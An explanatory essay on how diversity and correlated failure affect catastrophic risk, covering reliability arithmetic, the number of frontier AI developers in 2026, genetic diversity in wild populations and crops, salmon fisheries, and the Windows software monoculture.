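# Diversity as protection against catastrophe: from genetic variation to AI development

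## When diversity lowers risk and when it raises it

In the study of risk, a group is diverse if its members differ in ways that affect how they fail. Some people argue that diversity protects against disaster. A disease that kills every plant in a uniform field will often spare some plants in a mixed one, and many people infer that AI is safer when many organisations build many different systems. Others argue that each additional organisation building powerful AI adds another chance of disaster. Both arguments rest on sound arithmetic, but they apply to different kinds of system, and a change that makes one kind safer can make the other more dangerous.

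A monoculture is a population, field or industry in which nearly every unit is of the same kind. A polyculture contains several kinds. "Unit" here means anything that can fail, such as a plant, pump, bank or company.

### Variance, correlation and independence

A farm that harvests 9 tonnes one year and 11 the next has the same average as a farm that harvests 5 and then 15, but the second farm's owner has a much harder time. Variance measures how much the harvests vary by averaging the squared distance of each one from the farm's average of 10 tonnes. It is 1 for the first farm and 25 for the second.

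Two events are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Rolls of two dice are independent, but bad harvests on two neighbouring farms are not, because the same drought affects both. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, so if each has a probability of 0.1, the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Multiplying the probabilities of bad harvests on neighbouring farms would underestimate the chance that both harvests are bad.

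Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise and fall in step, and at −1 one rises as the other falls. For two yes-or-no events, such as the failure of each of two machines, a correlation of 0 means the events are independent. Failures are correlated when several units fail at once more often than they would if they failed independently. Čepin's *Common Cause Failures* describes the usual engineering case, in which several components have failed at the same time because of one shared root cause.

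### Two ways for a system to be lost

An all-must-fail system, which engineers call "parallel", is lost only if every unit fails. A one-failure system, which they call "series", is lost as soon as any unit fails. TU Delft's *System Reliability* uses a chain as its example of a one-failure system, since a chain breaks when any link breaks. Another example is a ring of dikes around a polder, where a single gap lets the water in. Building a second ring inside the first creates an all-must-fail system, because a flood must then breach both.

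Suppose a system has *n* independent units and each fails with probability *p*. If the system is lost only when all its units fail, the probability of losing it is *p*ⁿ. If a single failure is enough to lose the system, it survives only when every unit survives. Each unit survives with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them survive with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the probability of losing the system is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

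If five units each have a 10% chance of failing, a system that is lost only when all five fail has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being lost. A system that is lost when any one of them fails has a 41% chance. Adding a sixth unit lowers the first system's chance of loss to one in a million and raises the second's to 47%.

The same units can fall under either formula, so whether adding more makes a system safer depends on which loss is being considered. A hospital with five backup generators is an all-must-fail system for blackouts, since one working generator keeps the lights on. But each generator could also catch fire, so the hospital is a one-failure system for generator fires, and buying more generators raises that risk.

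### What likeness does to the arithmetic

Both formulas assume independence, and real units usually have something in common. A common-fate model is the simplest way to allow for that. With probability *c* all the units share one fate: they all fail (probability *p*) or all survive. Otherwise they fail independently, as before. The loss probabilities become

- all-must-fail system: *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ
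- one-failure system: *cp* + (1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In this model *c* is also the correlation between the failures of any two units, so it directly measures how alike the units are. The results below are for five units with *p* = 0.1.

| Likeness (*c*) | All-must-fail system lost | One-failure system lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
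| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Likeness hurts the all-must-fail system and helps the one-failure system. A higher *c* doesn't change the average number of failures, which is half a unit per trial in every row, but it concentrates them in fewer trials. All the units are then more likely to fail together, which is the only way the all-must-fail system is lost. The one-failure system is lost at the first failure, so four more in the same trial do no further harm, and it survives more often because more trials have no failures.

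However, raising the likeness from zero to just 1% makes the all-must-fail system about a hundred times more likely to be lost, while hardly improving the one-failure system. The lecture notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give a more extreme example with ten units, each with a 1% chance of failing. The probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but about 10⁻⁴ if the common-cause share is 1%. The huge apparent safety margins from multiplying failure probabilities therefore depend almost entirely on *c*, which is hard to know in advance. The same notes rate engineers' ability to anticipate a material or design flaw common to all the units as "very low".

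Adding units does not solve this problem. In the all-must-fail system, the probability of loss cannot fall below *cp*, which is 0.05 when *c* is 0.5. Five units almost reach that limit, and fifty more would lower the risk by a negligible amount. In the one-failure system, by contrast, each added unit raises the probability of loss, which approaches *cp* + (1 − *c*), or 0.55 in the same example.

Many systems lie between the extremes. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* describes an "r out of n" model, in which a system works as long as at least *r* of its *n* units work. In the common-fate model, likeness moves the probability of losing any such system towards *p*, the failure probability of a single unit. Likeness therefore raises the risk if a system of independent units would be safer than a single unit, and lowers it if that system would be less safe. For example,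 if each unit fails with probability 0.1, a five-unit system that can tolerate one failure but not two is lost with probability 0.08 when its units are independent, so likeness raises its risk slightly.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause takes out either every unit or none, whereas a real one may take out three out of five. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes one such all-or-nothing calculation, the beta factor model, as an option when data are scarce. For its own risk models, it uses a finer method that estimates from past events how often a failure involves exactly two units, exactly three, and so on. The finer method changes the numbers, but a tendency for units to fail together still has opposite effects on the two systems. TU Delft also shows this without the all-or-nothing assumption.

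### The floor under an average

Some losses add up. If a region grows wheat on many farms, it does not starve when one farm fails, but people can go hungry before every farm fails. The risk depends on the total harvest, or equivalently the average harvest per farm, and how much it varies from year to year.

Let each farm's harvest have variance *s*², and let every pair of farms have the same correlation *r*. The variance of the total of *n* farms has two parts: *n* terms of *s*², one for each farm, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of different farms. Turning the total into an average means dividing the variance by *n*², which gives

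*s*²[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*]

If the farms are independent, *r* is 0 and only *s*²/*n* remains. A hundred farms then have a hundredth of the variance of one, and more farms would reduce it further. If *r* is 0.5, five farms bring the variance down to 0.6*s*² and a hundred farms to 0.505*s*². As *n* grows, the 1/*n* terms shrink toward zero and the variance approaches *rs*². Only adding farms that respond differently to the weather can lower that limit, because they lower *r*.

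In this calculation, the average harvest doesn't depend on the number of farms or how much they differ. Spreading a crop over unlike farms makes the bad years milder and the good years less good. If the more varied farms also yield less, the region's harvests are steadier but smaller on average.

### Number, difference and care

People use "diversity" to mean three things, which are separate in the formulas. The first is the number of units, *n*. The second is how much the units differ from each other, which determines *c* or *r*. The third is how much they vary in carefulness, which makes *p* vary from unit to unit.

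More units do not necessarily mean more diversity. Perfect copies fail together, so if each has a 0.1 chance of failing, the probability of loss is 0.1 for five copies just as it is for one, whether loss requires every copy to fail or only one. The NRC warns that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design," and even units of different design will often share the same surroundings and maintenance routine. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, electric-motor pumps and steam-turbine pumps failed from the same cause. The plant had both kinds so that one problem would not stop them all, but the packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, failed in both. The difference that matters is in the part that fails, and it may be hard to say beforehand which part that will be.

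Differences in how careful units are can change the risk even when their average failure probability stays the same. Suppose that four units each fail with probability 0.05 and a fifth, careless one with probability 0.3, so the average is 0.1. If the units fail independently, a system that is lost only when all five fail is about five times safer than one made of five average units, because four of its units rarely fail. A system that is lost when any one unit fails becomes slightly worse, with a loss probability of 0.43 instead of 0.41. Most of that risk comes from the careless unit, since the other four alone would give 0.19.

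In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian treats reliability as the result of effort that people choose by weighing their own costs and benefits. In the "weakest link" case, reliability depends only on the smallest effort, as a city's defence may depend on the lowest point of its wall. Nobody gains by building higher than the least willing neighbour, so the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level for everyone. Adding more builders makes no difference to the wall if they are all alike, but if they differ, each newcomer may be the least willing so far, and reliability falls as the group grows.

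In Varian's weakest-link case, the harm from adding units comes entirely from differences in how careful they are. Risk in a one-failure system also rises with *n*, but it does so even when all units are equally careful. Five such units are riskier than one because each is a separate chance of bad luck, and this is the core of the argument that every added AI developer adds risk. A newcomer to a one-failure system can do harm either by being less careful or simply by adding another chance of bad luck, and the remedies differ. A minimum standard of care deals with differences in care but can only reduce the extra chance of bad luck.

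### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The number of frontier developers depends on how close to that level a company must be to count. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the frontier largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). El Periódico's June guide, *Quién es quién en la carrera por el dominio de la inteligencia* (2026), lists 13 leading companies, of which six are American, six are Chinese and one is from the European Union. Gul names more than twenty companies that make their own models. Besides the leading three, the American ones are xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.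 The Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan.

These companies' models differ in capability. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* places OpenAI, Google and Meta between them. Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon only in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow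 to nine months.

It is harder to establish how much the developers differ in care. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document setting out how the company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary. A published plan is also weak evidence of what a company actually does, so the count is little help in judging which developer is the least careful, or by how much.

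According to Gul, China's long list of developers means its national competitiveness has "no single point of failure", since the country would stay at the frontier even if one or two companies stumbled. China therefore has something like an all-must-fail system against losing its place at the frontier. But this protection depends on the companies failing independently, and they share at least one weakness, which is limited computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and Tom's Hardware describes American restrictions on advanced chips as slowing several Chinese developers at once.

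## How genetic diversity protects populations and crops

Members of a species carry different versions of the same genes, and some of these differences affect which members a drought or a new fungus will kill. A population's genetic diversity is the amount of this variation. A species dies out only when every member dies, and a few survivors can rebuild it. But a million potato plants descended from the tubers of one plant can all die of the same disease, because they are nearly identical genetically.

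Genetic differences reduce risk through several mechanisms. Some let a population survive even when most of its members die, and others keep harvests steady from year to year.

### What selection works on

Natural selection can change a population only if its members differ. According to Lande (2022), a population adapts when its members differ in traits that affect their fitness (roughly, how many surviving offspring they leave) and those differences are partly inherited.

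Breeders use the equation *R* = *h*²*S* to predict *R*, how far a trait's average will move in the next generation. *S* is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. *h*², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variance that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. Suppose the wheat in a field averages 100 cm tall and a breeder who wants shorter wheat sows seed only from plants that average 90 cm. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation will average 96 cm. If the plants were genetically identical, some would still be shorter because of poorer soil, but the heritability would be zero and the next generation would average 100 cm again.

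In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated a similar result for fitness itself, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness. The simplest version takes a few lines to derive. Let type *i* make up a fraction *pᵢ* of the population and grow at a constant rate *fᵢ*, and let *f̄* be the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average gain ground, so each fraction changes at the rate *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*). The average growth rate therefore changes at the rate

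Σ *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)*fᵢ* = Σ *pᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)²

and the right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates. (The two sides are equal because the differences from an average sum to zero.) If half the population grows by 10% a year and half by 30%, the variance is 0.01, and the average growth rate of 20% starts to rise by one percentage point a year. If everyone grows by 20%, it stays there.

A variance cannot be negative, so selection by itself can only raise average fitness, as *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* points out. Populations do not get steadily fitter, however, because selection is only one of the forces at work. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* notes that the simple reading of Fisher's statement holds only under very restrictive conditions. Fisher knew this. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*,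 revives a neglected equation from Fisher's book:

d*M*/d*t* = *W* − *D* − *M*/*C*

Here *M* is average fitness, *W* is the part of the genetic variance in fitness that the theorem covers, *D* is the rate at which a worsening environment lowers fitness, and *M*/*C* allows for crowding. If the climate keeps changing, a population needs some *W* just to maintain its fitness.

### A race against extinction

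A sudden change can be so severe that the average individual leaves fewer than one surviving offspring. The population then shrinks every generation and will die out unless it adapts first. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt named this escape "evolutionary rescue" in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments* (Barfield and Holt, 2016) restates the 1995 model, which combines the breeder's equation with a count of the population.

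Let *d* be the distance between the population's average trait and the ideal trait in the new environment. *P* is the variance of the trait, and *w* measures how well individuals with imperfect traits survive. In each generation, selection moves the parents' average a fraction *P*/(*w* + *P*) of the way towards the ideal, and the offspring keep a fraction *h*² of that move. The average number of surviving offspring is

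*W*ₘₐₓ √(*w*/(*w* + *P*)) exp[−*d*²/2(*w* + *P*)]

where *W*ₘₐₓ is the number that a perfectly adapted individual leaves.

Suppose two populations of 10,000 have *P* = 1, *w* = 9 and *W*ₘₐₓ = 1.5, and a change in the environment puts the ideal 4 units away. Both shrink by 36% in the first generation. The population with a heritability of 0.5 stops shrinking after 8 generations, with about 1,700 individuals left, while the one with a heritability of 0.1 stops after 41 generations, with three left. In the model, which leaves out chance, even the second population recovers, but a real population that small would probably die out in the next bad winter.

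In computer simulations, Barfield and Holt let 100 populations evolve under identical conditions for 1,000 generations, so that they differed only by chance. They then made 100 copies of each population and exposed every copy to the same sudden change. Overall, 44% of the copies survived, but 98% of the copies of one population did and only 3% of the copies of another. Genetic variance at the time of the change accounted for about half of the differences in survival. Small populations also tend to lose genetic variation, which slows adaptation and shrinks them further. When Barfield and Holt added this feedback to the 1995 model, a population of 1,000 recovered, but an otherwise identical one of 700 died out.

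Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, study a simpler case, in which a single rare variant of one gene can save the population. Suppose the ordinary type shrinks by 1% each generation and carriers of the variant increase by 1%. Even a useful variant often vanishes while it is rare, because its few carriers happen to die young. Each copy's chance of founding a lasting line is about twice the variant's growth rate, or 2% here, so one copy will probably not save the population. But rescue fails only if every copy is lost, so the all-must-fail formula applies again, and with fifty copies the chance of rescue is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

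Mutation can also produce the variant after the change, but only until the population dies out. If the variant arises at a rate *u* per individual and a population of *N* shrinks by a fraction *a* per generation, about *Nu*/*a* new copies will appear before the population is gone. Existing copies are therefore the more likely source of rescue if their starting frequency is above *u*/*a*. This threshold is lower when the decline is faster, so a rapidly shrinking population depends more on variation it already has. For a mutation rate of one in a million, the threshold is 3 copies in 10,000 individuals if the population declines by 0.33% per generation, and 1 in 100,000 if it declines by 10%.

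A population is rescued because many of its members die or fail to breed, which is how the better suited type replaces the less suited one. In the example with 1% rates, populations that recover first fall from 10,000 to about 1,400 on average, reaching that low point some 265 generations after the change. The variant's descendants then refill the habitat, and the ordinary type dies out. Rescue can also save populations that people want to get rid of. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* describes the same process in pests, whose large numbers and fast breeding often let a single new mutation save them from a chemical that would otherwise have wiped them out.

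*How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* reports that controlled experiments support the main prediction that large, genetically diverse populations are easier to rescue. Extinction in the wild is harder to study. *Demography and environment modulate the effects of genetic diversity on extinction risk* (DiLeo, Nair and colleagues, 2024) combined genetic data from thousands of butterflies with ecological records from hundreds of local populations. It found strong associations between genetic diversity and extinction, but they depended on context, so a single measure of diversity will not reliably show which population is in danger.

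### Hedging against bad years

Rescue applies when the environment undergoes one lasting change. Many environments fluctuate instead, and a lineage living in one can gain from bet hedging, which means giving up some average success to reduce the variation between good and bad years.

Suppose that wet and dry years are equally common. A specialist plant leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, while a hedger leaves 1.4 and 1.0. The specialist averages more offspring per year, 1.6 against 1.2, but the hedger's population grows faster over time. This is because each year's offspring are the next year's parents, so growth multiplies from year to year instead of adding up. One wet and one dry year multiply the specialists by 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, and the hedgers by 1.4 × 1.0, or 1.4. The yearly growth factor is the square root of each product, called the geometric mean, which is 0.77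 for the specialists and 1.18 for the hedgers. If each type starts with 1,000 plants, ten wet and ten dry years in any order will leave 6 specialists and about 29,000 hedgers.

The average of 1.6 is still correct, and it means that the expected number of specialists grows about 12,000-fold over twenty years. But nearly all of that growth comes from rare twenty-year sequences with far more wet years than dry, and a lineage lives through only one sequence. The specialist does outgrow the hedger when more than 68% of years are wet.

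A lineage can also hedge by making its offspring differ. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* calls delayed germination the classic example. Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert spread germination over several years, so that one drought cannot kill all their offspring. Suppose, as before, that every seed that germinates leaves 3 seeds in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, and that 90% of the seeds that stay in the soil survive each year. A lineage whose seeds all germinate shrinks by an average of 23% a year, and one whose seeds all stay dormant shrinks by 10%, so both eventually die out. If half the seeds germinate and half wait, the yearly factors are 1.95 and 0.55, with a geometric mean of 1.04, so the lineage grows. The seeds need not differ genetically, because plants with identical genes can produce seeds that germinate at different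 times.

In field data, desert plants whose success varies more from year to year keep a larger share of their seeds in the soil, as bet hedging predicts. This does not settle the theory, because the cause could run the other way. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size* suggests that a large store of buried seed allows plants to evolve riskier behaviour above ground. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that survival depends on how widely growth rates vary, as well as on their geometric mean. A small population may die out in its first few bad years even if its long-run growth rate is above one.

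### Parasites and common hosts

Most people who warn against monocultures are thinking of disease. Suppose that a fungus's spores land on plants at random, and that in a uniform field each infected plant infects three others. The number of new infections then triples every round. If the field instead contains equal numbers of four varieties, and the fungus can attack only one of them, three-quarters of the spores land on plants they cannot infect. Each infected plant then infects only 0.75 others on average, so the epidemic dies out. Four strains of the fungus would also die out if each could attack only a different variety. But the mixture would not slow a strain that could attack all four.

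Parasites also evolve. Strains that can infect the most common host type have the most hosts available and multiply fastest, so common types suffer more than rare ones, which often escape infection. If a rare type becomes common, strains that can infect it spread too. Parasites can keep a host population varied by repeatedly reducing whichever type is most common.

Farming often removes genetic diversity. In the 1840s many of Ireland's poorest people lived almost entirely on one kind of potato, the Lumper. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all Lumpers were genetically almost identical, and they had very little resistance to the blight that reached Ireland in 1845. Blight ruined the crop in several of the following years, and about a million people died. Uniformity was only part of the cause. The same blight destroyed potatoes across much of northern Europe without causing famine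 on that scale. In Ireland, poverty and the British government's inadequate relief made the crop failure much deadlier.

The 1970 maize epidemic in the United States is a purer case. Breeders produce hybrid seed by crossing two lines, and they must stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. Removing the male flowers by hand takes a lot of labour, so breeders adopted a cheaper method. They used Texas cytoplasm, a type of maize cell material that plants inherit from the mother and that stops them from making fertile pollen. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* describes the gene responsible, T-*urf13*, which also makes maize sensitive to a toxin from the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. According to *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, a previously unseen strain called Race T caused the epidemic, and it differed from the milder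 known strain in making that toxin.

The hybrids differed in many other genes, but these differences could not protect them because they shared the one gene that Race T's toxin acted on. Similarly, pumps of two different designs at the Sequoyah nuclear plant failed together because they used the same packing. Breeders had deliberately spread the trait they wanted, not knowing that the weakness came with it. *Recent advances in the population biology and management* reports that southern corn leaf blight reached South Africa in 1974 and that breeders there withdrew Texas cytoplasm from their programmes.

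### Mixed crops in the field

Crop failures show that uniform fields can be vulnerable, but they don't show how much a mixture would have helped. Youyong Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of mixing varieties on farms in Yunnan, in south-western China. Farmers there prized glutinous rice, but it suffered badly from rice blast, a fungal disease that modern hybrid rice mostly resisted. The researchers planted the two together and compared these fields with fields of a single variety. In the mixed fields, the glutinous rice had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more, according to an account of the team's 2000 *Nature* paper in Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the work. The hybrids had much less to gain, so the benefit to a whole field was smaller.

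By the end of the two-year experiment, farmers had stopped using fungicides, according to ECHOcommunity, a network for agricultural development. ECHOcommunity also reports that the glutinous plants were taller than the hybrids and may have yielded more partly because they caught more light, and that some combinations of varieties did not control blast at all. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Feet of clay* (2007) reports that the trial grew from 3,300 hectares in 1999 to more than 200,000 in 2002, and takes this as proof that the method works. This growth is good evidence that farmers found the method worthwhile, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from less disease.

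The trial also doesn't show exactly why there was less disease. Resistant plants between vulnerable ones block some of the spores. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests another reason, based on later work in the rice terraces of Yuanyang. The glutinous rice and the hybrids belonged to different subspecies, japonica and indica, and blast strains specialise on one or the other. Each strain would then have had difficulty infecting many of the plants around it.

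Most mixtures of crop varieties help much less than those in Yunnan. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, cite earlier reviews that found mixtures yielded about 2–4% more on average than single varieties, and that the advantage was larger where parasites were common. In 11 studies of stem rust in wheat, mixing varieties reduced the disease by an average of 28%, but some mixtures had more rust than the single varieties. *Upland rice varietal mixtures in Madagascar* reports larger gains, with mixtures producing 54% more grain than monocultures at one site and 36% more at another.

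### What the pooled studies found

Gibson and Nguyen's analysis is the broadest test of whether diversity reduces disease. They combined 102 studies of 81 host-parasite pairs and separated experiments from surveys of wild populations. In an experiment, researchers set the diversity of each group of hosts and expose every group to the parasite, while in a survey they measure existing diversity and disease.

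| Type of study | Number of studies | Result for more diverse populations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on crops | 55 | about 50% less parasitism |
| Experiments on other hosts | 25 | about 20% less parasitism |
| Surveys of wild populations | 22 | no consistent difference |

The figure for crops is probably so high partly because people design crop mixtures. Breeders know which varieties resist which diseases, and a single gene often determines resistance, so researchers can combine varieties whose weaknesses don't overlap. The crop studies also dealt mainly with fungal diseases of cereals, and 29 of them were about wheat. Diversity in genes unrelated to the disease is unlikely to protect a population as much.

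Gibson and Nguyen attribute the missing pattern in wild populations to diversity and disease affecting each other. Diversity can reduce parasitism, but heavy parasitism can also increase diversity by killing the most common types. These effects would produce opposite correlations between diversity and parasitism, so they may cancel out across the surveys. Among threatened species, Gibson and Nguyen found that less diverse populations had more parasites, with a correlation of −0.54. Such species have often lost diversity for reasons other than parasitism, such as shrinking habitat. The researchers added this comparison after planning the study, so it needs confirmation.

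Experts also disagree about which parasites diversity protects against. Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, combined 67 results from 23 studies that did not involve farming and concluded that diversity protects hosts whether a parasite attacks one species or many. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, merged their data with Gibson and Nguyen's, leaving out plants, and analysed 211 results from 48 studies. Overall, greater diversity lowered parasite success by a modest 0.29 standard deviations. The reduction was clear for parasites that attack a single species (0.54 to 0.76), but for those that attack several species (0.23 to 0.42) the data could not rule out zero effect.

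The newer result agrees with the arithmetic for the mixed field, in which a fungus that could attack all four varieties spread as fast as before. But it is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Paplauskas had to use the number of species a parasite attacks as a stand-in for how closely it matches particular genes within a species. A parasite that infects many species might still infect some members of each more easily than others.

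Paplauskas also tested whether diversity makes the size of epidemics more predictable, so that it varies less from one population to another, and found no overall effect in the pooled evidence. Diverse populations should still have less disease on average.

### Salmon that rise and fall out of step

Genetic differences between populations can keep a species' total numbers steadier, even if they don't raise the average. Sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska, return from the sea to breed in the streams and lakes where they hatched, and each population adapts to its own waters. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports detectable genetic differences between sockeye in streams less than a mile apart. A warm or dry year that harms one population may suit another, so their numbers do not all fall together. Ecologists call this steadiness the portfolio effect,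 after investors' practice of holding many different assets.

In 2010, Daniel Schindler, Ray Hilborn and colleagues estimated how much population diversity protects the salmon fishery. Without that diversity, the fishery would have to close once every two or three years instead of once every 25, according to SeafoodSource's *Population diversity vital to salmon fisheries*. Nobody has observed this tenfold difference directly, because the estimate compares the real fishery with a hypothetical one. But a fishery closes only when the total catch would be too small, and the chance of such a year depends heavily on how much the total varies. If yearly returns followed a bell curve and fell below the closing level once in 25 years, doubling their standard deviation would bring closures to about one year in five.

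Hatcheries and dams have reduced the genetic diversity of chinook salmon in California's Sacramento River, and the young fish all head to sea at around the same time, whereas young sockeye in Alaska's Bristol Bay leave over a period of months, according to InvestigateWest. A short period of poor conditions at sea can therefore harm most of a year's chinook. The Sacramento fishery closed in the late 2000s, and some fisheries scientists argue that greater diversity could have prevented the closure. The two places differ in many other ways, including how many people live nearby, so Alaska's steadier catch cannot be credited to diversity alone.

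*Improved viability of populations with diverse life history portfolios* (Greene, Hall and colleagues, 2010) compared nine Bristol Bay fish populations by how much the fish in each varied in the years they spent in fresh water and at sea. More varied populations had steadier growth. They grew more slowly over one or two generations but faster over longer periods. A manager who judged them on a few years' results would have preferred the more uniform populations.

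The portfolio effect has the same limit as averaging across many farms. It can smooth out the effects of conditions that differ between streams, but a change in the ocean that harms all the salmon at once will lower the total, however many populations there are.

### What diversity costs

The slow early growth of varied salmon populations resembles the bet hedger's lower average. Crop mixtures have a similar drawback, although they tend to yield slightly more than the average of their varieties grown alone. If one variety yields 10 tonnes and another 8, a mixture that yields 3% more than their average produces about 9.3, still less than the better variety alone. A farmer who knew in advance which variety would do best would therefore plant only that one. Mixtures also complicate the harvest. The Yunnan farmers could separate the two kinds of rice because they harvested by hand, which would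 be too slow on a large mechanised farm.

A diverse population also carries harmful variants, some of which would become useful after a change. *Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) models a slightly harmful variant that later becomes essential for survival. In the model, populations of intermediate size had the highest risk of extinction. In a very small population, chance can make the variant common before the change comes. In a very large one, selection keeps the variant rare, but enough individuals carry it for some to survive. A population of intermediate size may have too few carriers.

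Grafen's model can be used to calculate how much variation maximizes a population's average growth. Mutation adds variation at a rate *μ*², the ideal trait moves at a speed *λ*, and *τ* is larger when selection is weaker. Once the population has settled into a steady pattern, variation lowers average growth by *μ*/2*τ*, because it scatters individuals around the ideal. Lagging behind the moving ideal lowers growth by a further *λ*²/2*μ*², and this loss shrinks as mutation increases. The total loss is smallest when *μ*³ = 2*τλ*². In this model, the best amount of mutation is therefore zero if the environment never changes, and it rises with the speed of change. If the ideal moves eight times as fast, the best value of *μ* is four times as large.

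Mixing populations can also do harm. When parents are adapted to different conditions, their offspring may be less fit, which biologists call outbreeding depression. If salmon from a stream with an early breeding season mate with salmon from a stream with a late one, their young may breed at a time that suits neither stream. Conservationists who bring in outsiders to restore a population's diversity therefore have to consider where the outsiders come from.

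Variety among species raises a separate problem because species affect one another. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May studied a mathematical ecosystem of *n* species that would each return to a steady level if left alone. He linked a fraction *L* of the possible pairs at random, with effects of typical strength *σ*. A large system of this kind returns to balance after a small disturbance only if *σ*√(*nL*) is less than 1. With a tenth of the pairs linked, *σ* must be below 0.32 for 100 species and below 0.16 for 400. Real ecosystems are not linked at random, so May's result shows that diversity alone cannot guarantee stability, but not that diverse ecosystems are fragile. The failure formulas for pumps and farms omit this danger because they assume that a new unit does not disturb the existing ones.

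### Variation kept on purpose

Natural selection does not preserve variation for future emergencies. The variant in Tanaka and Wahl's model survived even though selection was slowly removing it. Parasites preserve rare types only because being rare is an advantage at the time. Desert plants hedge against drought because past droughts killed lineages that did not, so they would not have evolved to hedge against a kind of drought that has never happened. Barfield and Holt add that selection can even drive a population extinct if a trait's success depends strongly on how common it is. Variation can also protect one population at the expense of another, as when a fungus evolves to overcome a crop's defences. Dangerous variants among AI systems raise a similar worry.

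Seed banks store varieties that few farmers now want to grow, in case breeders need their genes later. *The Genome of the Rice Variety Mowanggu Provides Insight Into Resistance* describes traditional rice varieties as natural reservoirs of variation, much of which modern high-yielding rice has lost. Wild species have no comparable store for most of their variation. *Large future genetic diversity losses are predicted from conservation indicators* uses population declines in 5,579 vertebrate species to estimate that they have lost an average of about 14% of their genetic diversity over four decades. Once a variant has disappeared, it returns only if mutation produces it again.

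Rice growing in Niigata, Japan, shows that people can choose precisely which traits of a crop vary. The main variety there, Koshihikari, is popular for its taste but vulnerable to blast, and mixing it with unrelated varieties would have spoiled the uniform grain that buyers wanted. Breeders instead developed several lines of Koshihikari with different resistance to blast but the same eating quality. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) reports that farmers planted the mixture on 94,000 hectares in 2005. Researchers monitor which strains of blast are spreading, and seed suppliers change the proportions of the lines to match.

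## Diversity as a safeguard in software and finance

The rice breeders in Niigata knew which disease they had to guard against. Engineers and bank regulators have also used diversity as a safeguard for computers, programs and investments, but usually without knowing where the next failure would come from.

### The Windows monoculture

In 2002 Windows accounted for 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that this dominance endangered society the way growing a single crop endangers a farmer. All seven were computer-security specialists, and the trade association that published the paper had long opposed Microsoft's monopoly.

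Their main evidence was the damage done by worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. A second, identical computer protects a business against a disk failure in the first, but not against a worm that can infect both. Slammer also spread because many users had not installed a fix for the flaw it exploited, which Microsoft had released six months before the worm appeared.

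Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry. A worm that could attack only one operating system would then leave at least half the machines uninfected, but it would still spread among the rest. Mixing varieties can stop a crop disease that spreads slowly, but an infected computer can reach thousands of others. If each infected computer would infect 100 others in a uniform network, it would still infect 50 if half the machines were immune.

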